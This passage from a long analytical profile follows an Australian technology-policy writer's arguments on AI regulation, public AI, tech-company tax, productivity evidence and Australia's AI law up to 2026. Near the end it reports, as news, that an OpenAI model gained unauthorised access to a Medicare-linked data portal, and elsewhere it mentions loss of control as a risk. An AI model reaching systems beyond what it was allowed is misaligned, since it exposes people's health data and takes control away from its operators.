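The consultation partly supports Guiao, because industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer groups and academics were more likely to want new ones. But a preference for existing law is not a sign of bad faith. Nicholas Davis, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, told The New Daily (2023) that most of the necessary laws already existed and needed updating and enforcing. On privacy, Guiao himself proposed amending an existing Act.

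### The case for shared principles

People who promoted responsible AI replied that businesses were already using the technology and needed practical guidance before Parliament acted. In June 2023 the National AI Centre released a guide by the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, on putting Australia's eight voluntary AI ethics principles into practice. In CSIRO's *New report to help business implement responsible AI* (2023), Gradient's chief executive, Bill Simpson-Young, argued that changing standards should not distract organisations from practices "known to be effective today". One of these is telling people when they are dealing with an AI system. Fairness takes more work because its meaning depends on the case, so he wanted a system's owner to consult the people it affects.

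In the hiring example, a hospital that followed this advice might have found the problem with career gaps before rejecting anyone. Principles can also shape what professionals consider normal, as respect for patients' consent has done in medicine, and a law works better when the people subject to it already accept its purpose.

According to the same release, 82% of businesses believed they were practising AI responsibly, but fewer than 24% had measures in place to ensure it. CSIRO presented the gap as a reason for more guidance. In *Doing AI well*, Solar (2024) likewise said that industry wanted to use AI well but found it hard to work out how. The figures support Guiao's argument at least as well as CSIRO's, because they show how easily a business can call its use of AI responsible without taking steps to ensure that it is.

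Guiao's October column discussed the centre's Responsible AI Network. One of the network's partners, the Human Technology Institute at UTS, agreed with him about enforcement. In UTS's *HTI joins Responsible AI Network as knowledge partner*, the institute called for "much more than aspirational ethical principles", including legal protections that regulators vigorously enforce. Guiao called work on principles worthwhile. His objection applies most strongly when a company offers principles as a substitute for law, and much less to a guide that helps a hospital test its software.

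### Extreme forecasts

Guiao dismissed the most dramatic predictions about AI. In the submission he wrote that they ranged from the end of life on Earth to tremendous economic growth or even an end to scarcity, and that "these extremes are little more than hype". He later added that doomsday scenarios "can appear far-fetched" but that other highly dangerous scenarios were very plausible, such as political manipulation, social scoring and military automation. His first InnovationAus column repeats the range of predictions without calling them hype.

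Guiao gave no argument for dismissing the extremes, although experts were already disputing the point. In the week the consultation opened, the press reported that some 350 AI researchers and executives had warned about extinction. Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian advocacy group, asked the government in its submission to acknowledge catastrophic and existential risks (*Safe and Responsible AI*).

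The concern has since spread within the companies. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took both extremes seriously. He expected AI to help create "a world of abundance" and also listed loss of control among its risks.

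Neither text predicts extinction. Guiao's suspicion of companies that warn about their own products is reasonable, and Amodei acknowledged that critics had accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulations that would favour it. But hype poorly explains why employees would ask for the means to slow their own work, and dismissing the warnings on that basis looks weaker now than it did in 2023. Guiao could have included loss of control in his risk register without endorsing any forecast of extinction.

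### SXSW Sydney and the title of director

On 18 October 2023 Guiao appeared at the SXSW Sydney festival in a session called "Who Needs Humans, Anyway?", part of *Burning Platforms*, a fortnightly podcast about the politics of technology. The festival advertised the session as a discussion of whether machines could surpass human creativity, whether progress had to mean automation, and how AI would affect minority groups.

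The festival listed him as director of the Centre for Responsible Technology, whereas the July submission had called him a research fellow, so he probably became director between July and October, though the exact date is not public. He moved to Per Capita before the end of the year.

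## Work at Per Capita since December 2023

Guiao and Peter Lewis left the Australia Institute together. In December 2023 they announced the Centre of the Public Square at Per Capita, with Lewis as convenor and Guiao as "Responsible Technology Director". In their launch post on Per Capita's website, they thanked the Australia Institute for supporting their earlier work and gave no reason for the move. Guiao's title on later pages is "Director of Responsible Technology", so he appears to direct one area of the centre's work rather than the whole centre.

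The new centre planned to argue for policies that give communities more control over technology, run pilot projects in civic participation, and eventually connect the participants through their own platform. Guiao and Lewis, who had started with a design for a national network in *The Public Square Project*, would now start with small groups. The first pilot, with the Australian Disability Dialogue, involved academics, families and people who use the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for Australians with disabilities. A pilot of that size can test whether moderated discussion works before anyone pays for a platform.

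Lewis and Guiao were less careful in the post about the harm that platforms do. They blamed algorithms for the failure of the Yes campaign in the 2023 referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament, but offered no evidence. About 60% of voters chose No, the opposition parties campaigned against the proposal, and no Australian referendum has succeeded without support from both major parties. Misinformation may have reduced the Yes vote, but ordinary politics could explain the result.

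### A Public, Australian AI

In May 2024 Guiao extended his argument for a public social network to AI. In *A Public, Australian AI*, written for Per Capita, he argued that the government should build AI that Australians own and that serves the public instead of shareholders.

He started with Australia's dependence on foreign companies. According to CSIRO figures he cited, 73% of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, came from the United States and 15% from China. Australia produced a notable share of the world's AI research but had struggled for 20 years to turn research into products.

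Two of his cases show how dependence can go wrong. During the Black Summer bushfires of 2020, satellite images meant to track the fires in real time arrived 24 hours late, and they showed Australia in less detail than the United States, where the system's operators were based. Later, Microsoft withdrew without warning from negotiations over a top-secret cloud service for the Department of Defence, which disrupted several sensitive projects. A government that ran its services on a foreign AI model would face the same risk, although neither case involved one.

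Guiao wanted AI to be sovereign, meaning that a country controls its own models, data and computing, and also to have a non-profit purpose. He asked for both because an Australian company could own a model and still design it to keep people clicking, while a public agency could use an American model for purely civic purposes. He also pointed out that Nvidia's chief executive, who was urging governments to build sovereign AI, would profit from selling them the equipment. An Australian public model would probably still need Nvidia's chips, and Guiao did not propose a way around that.

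He made five proposals:

- tax the largest technology companies on more of their Australian income
- if that proves impossible, charge the largest AI companies a special levy
- create a Public AI Commission to arrange payment for Australian news, creative work and population statistics, and to check that companies use data safely
- require companies to make foundation models and their datasets open source, especially for universities and researchers
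- build non-profit AI in the public service and community organisations, with grants to encourage it

The Commission would fill a gap in his 2023 submission, which had asked AI companies to pay for training data without naming anyone to negotiate the price. But payment is hard to combine with open datasets. If a company had to publish its training data and that data included a novel, anyone could copy the novel for free. Guiao described payment as the more commercial arrangement and openness as a benefit to the whole community, but did not say which should take priority. He could have proposed limiting the openness rule to the models, or giving researchers supervised access to the data.

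Like his plan for an ABC network, his proposal for a public model also included no cost estimate. Canada's AI package of more than C$2 billion, which he mentioned, gives some idea of the scale. Non-profit applications would be a cheaper start, since a department could, for example, adapt an existing open model to explain disability payments instead of training its own.

Guiao cited a January 2024 poll by Essential, the company Lewis helped to run, as evidence of public concern. In the poll, 45% of people thought AI carried more risk than opportunity and 21% thought the opposite. These results suggest unease about AI, but they do not show that people want a public alternative.

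### The Microsoft tax figures

The tax proposal relies on Australian Taxation Office data that *The Sydney Morning Herald* had compiled. These are the main figures for 2021–22:

| Company | Total income | Taxable income | Taxable share of total | Tax payable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A$6.30 billion | A$401 million | 6.4% | A$120 million |
| Microsoft Datacenter (Australia) | A$1.09 billion | A$0 | 0% | A$0 |
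| Google Australia | A$1.79 billion | A$326 million | 18.2% | A$83 million |
| Facebook Australia | A$1.15 billion | A$101 million | 8.8% | A$30 million |

Guiao concluded that the companies' tax structures let them pay "a much lower rate of tax than they should be paying". But Microsoft's A$120 million in tax was 30% of its taxable income, the full company rate. It was only 1.9% of total income because companies are taxed on profit, and total income includes the money that goes to costs. Any business with high costs will have a low ratio of tax to total income, even if it avoids no tax.

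Suppose Microsoft's Australian company sells a software licence for A$100, after paying its American parent A$90 for it and spending A$4 on staff and offices. Its taxable income is A$6. If an unrelated distributor would also have paid A$90, the company has not avoided any tax. If a fair price was A$60, A$30 of profit has left Australia untaxed. Taxable income is 6% of revenue in both cases, so that ratio cannot show whether the company avoided tax.

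To find out, an investigator would need to know what Microsoft's companies charge one another and what margins independent distributors earn, and Guiao supplied neither. He could have strengthened his case with Microsoft's worldwide accounts, which show an operating profit of about 42% of revenue for the same financial year. The difference is large enough to justify an investigation, but it is not proof, because Microsoft can argue that most of the profit belongs to the country where it developed the software.

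Even a successful investigation might not pay for much AI. If the tax office doubled Microsoft's taxable income, the government would collect another A$120 million a year, compared with the A$5 billion that Microsoft had pledged to invest in Australian cloud services and AI. A levy on revenue would be harder to avoid, because it would not depend on prices that a company sets internally. However, companies would owe it even when they made a loss, and they could pass it on to their customers.

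### Checking for MistAIkes

In 2025 the policy debate turned to whether AI could revive Australia's slow productivity growth. Per Capita responded that August with a literature review, *Checking for MistAIkes, the hidden negative externalities in the AI productivity debate*. Negative externalities are harms to people who had no part in the decision that caused them.

The review's landing page lists no author. Guiao discussed the findings two weeks later in a column, Per Capita's *AI is the not silver bullet to a sluggish economy* (2025), but he called the review "a new report" and did not say he wrote it. He may have written it, since it falls within his area at the centre, but it is safer to attribute it to Per Capita.

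The reviewers looked for studies of real workplaces, by credible independent institutions, that took account of harms as well as benefits. They objected that many favourable results came from short laboratory studies or from research that technology companies had produced or commissioned. They grouped their findings into four themes:

- Productivity gains are uneven and unclear, and will probably take many years to arrive.
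- AI often creates extra work or new tasks.
- Workers face new problems, including weaker thinking skills, extra pressure, and fewer chances for young people to learn a job.
- Job losses, legal liability, privacy and copyright are still unresolved.

Per Capita wanted evidence-based "counterpoints" to the industry's claims and did not try to cover all the research. Such a review can show what goes wrong when organisations adopt AI, but not how often it does or whether AI raises productivity on average.

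The largest study Guiao described was Danish. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and again in 2024. They covered 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. According to the statistics website FlowingData (2025), they found that AI had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Guiao took this to mean that AI "hardly made a difference". That is true of pay and hours, but the records would not show whether employees who finished their work faster produced more for the same salary.

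His remark that experienced programmers lost time correcting AI's mistakes matches a 2025 trial by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial's 16 developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Coding models have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is a poor guide to programming today. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still a good reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

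Guiao also warned of "cognitive debt", a term from *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), in which Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. The people who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connections between brain regions and had more trouble quoting what they had just written. This was a small laboratory experiment, the kind of evidence that Per Capita distrusted when the results favoured AI. Guiao also used research in which Atlassian, a software company that has invested heavily in AI, found that managers expected far more from AI than workers experienced. The finding is more believable because it goes against Atlassian's interests, but Atlassian is not the kind of independent institution that the reviewers wanted.

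### Evidence since the review

Newer studies support Per Capita's view that the gains are uneven, but they make it harder to argue that AI has little effect on work. In March 2026 the Danish economists Humlum and Vestergaard reported in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* that most employers in the exposed occupations had introduced chatbots and that workers noticed productivity benefits. They also found new tasks connected with AI. These fit the review's second theme, although a new task can be valuable work as well as a burden.

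Businesses have been slower to see results. In a survey published in February 2026 by the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, more than 80% of about 6,000 senior managers in four countries, including Australia, reported no change in sales per employee over three years. American labour productivity has grown faster since 2022, at 2.4% a year compared with about 1.3% from 2013 to 2019, but *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that there was too little data to credit AI for the increase.

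The most likely explanation is that individuals save time before their employers reorganise work to make use of it. Guiao made a similar point when he compared AI with steam and electricity, which took decades to spread through the economy. But most of these studies measured the effects of older and weaker models, so they are not a reliable basis for predicting that AI will take as long.

### The Productivity Commission and an AI Act

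Guiao's main opponent in this debate was the Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy. In August 2025 the interim report of its *Harnessing data and digital technology* inquiry recommended a "growth-focused approach" to regulating AI. In his column of 3 September, Guiao accused the commission of repeating the technology companies' message by questioning the need for national AI regulation and implying that copyright should not obstruct progress. He called for a national AI Act and a central body, such as an AI Commissioner, to administer it. Later that month, Per Capita's *Submission to the Productivity Commission’s Five pillars of productivity inquiry* (2025) repeated the request for a commissioner or central body.

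In its final report in December, the Productivity Commission (2025) estimated that AI would probably raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over ten years, or only about 0.4% a year. It valued the gain at some A$116 billion but stressed how uncertain this was, calling it a "back of the envelope" figure and calculating A$26 billion from the lowest of the estimates in other studies. Guiao and the commission therefore disagreed less about the economics than his column suggests.

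Guiao and the commission disagreed more about law. The commission wanted AI-specific rules only as a last resort, for uses where the government could neither adapt existing law nor write a rule that applied to any technology. As Guiao said, it opposed economy-wide laws such as the European Union's AI Act, but it did not oppose regulation in general. It asked the government to finish its reviews of gaps in existing law, publish them and act on them. It also considered changes to copyright law premature and recommended three years of monitoring, which Guiao had reason to welcome.

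The commission's approach works well when a regulator already has responsibility for a harm and can discover it, but less well for someone like the job applicant in the earlier example, who may never learn that software ranked her. Parliament could require employers to tell her, either by amending discrimination law or by passing an AI Act. An Act would cover many industries at once, and a commissioner could notice that one faulty product was causing complaints in several of them. But the commissioner's work could overlap with the work of the privacy and consumer regulators. Guiao did not explain in his column how they would divide it, or what powers and penalties the commissioner would have.

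### The national AI plan and the law in 2026

The government at first took a position close to the Productivity Commission's. In 2024 it had proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, but its National AI Plan, released in December 2025, relied on existing laws instead. The commission welcomed the decision.

Ministers began to add specific rules in 2026. In July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised laws to govern data centres' use of power and water and protect creative copyright, according to The Jakarta Post's *Australian PM says to enact laws to govern AI* (2026). Operators of large data centres would have to put as much power into the grid as they used. The government also set up an Office of AI to coordinate its policies but had not settled how to reform copyright, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards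 for large-scale data centres* (2026).

In September the government ordered a review after OpenAI reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced legislation for companies that develop the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), these companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and report incidents quickly to the government. A new regulator could impose significant penalties.

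Until Parliament passes that legislation, Australia will continue to rely mainly on general laws such as those on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination. Like Guiao's AI Commissioner, the proposed regulator would be a central body with legal powers, and the government's plan is more specific than anything in his column. But its job would be much narrower. It would not help a rejected job applicant or obtain payment for an author. There is no sign that Guiao's proposal influenced the decision, which followed directly from the Medicare breach.

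### Submissions and latest known role

Guiao's centre also made submissions to government inquiries. Per Capita's *Responsible Technology* page lists eight from 2024 and 2025 but does not name their authors, so it is unclear whether Guiao wrote any of them.

| Date | Subject | Position or concern |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Doxxing, the malicious publication of personal details | It can put people in physical danger |
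| June 2024 | Review of the Online Safety Act | The law deals with harmful content but neglects the systems that create risks |
| July 2024 | Parliamentary committee on social media | Platforms amplify division by design |
| August 2024 | ACCC inquiry into digital platform services | Praised the inquiry's work on market power |
| October 2024 | Mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI | AI should benefit most Australians, not only large technology companies |
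| October 2024 | Privacy law amendments | Supported the bill but recommended changes |
| February 2025 | Automated decisions by government | Rules must remain relevant as technology changes |
| September 2025 | Productivity Commission inquiry | Wanted an AI Commissioner or central body |

The Online Safety Act submission continues the argument of *The Public Square Project*, that removing bad posts cannot fix a system that promotes them.

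Guiao was director of responsible technology at Per Capita as of September 2025, according to his column that month, the latest dated page that gives his job. Undated contributor pages at Tech Policy Press and Crikey give the same title. Monash University Publishing still describes him as a research fellow at the Australia Institute, which has been out of date since 2023.

In August 2026 the newest item on Per Capita's responsible technology page was the September 2025 submission, though Guiao may have published elsewhere since. He probably still holds the post, but this cannot be confirmed from Per Capita's *The Centre of the Public Square* page, which mentions Lewis and the regular presenters of the *Burning Platforms* podcast but not Guiao.
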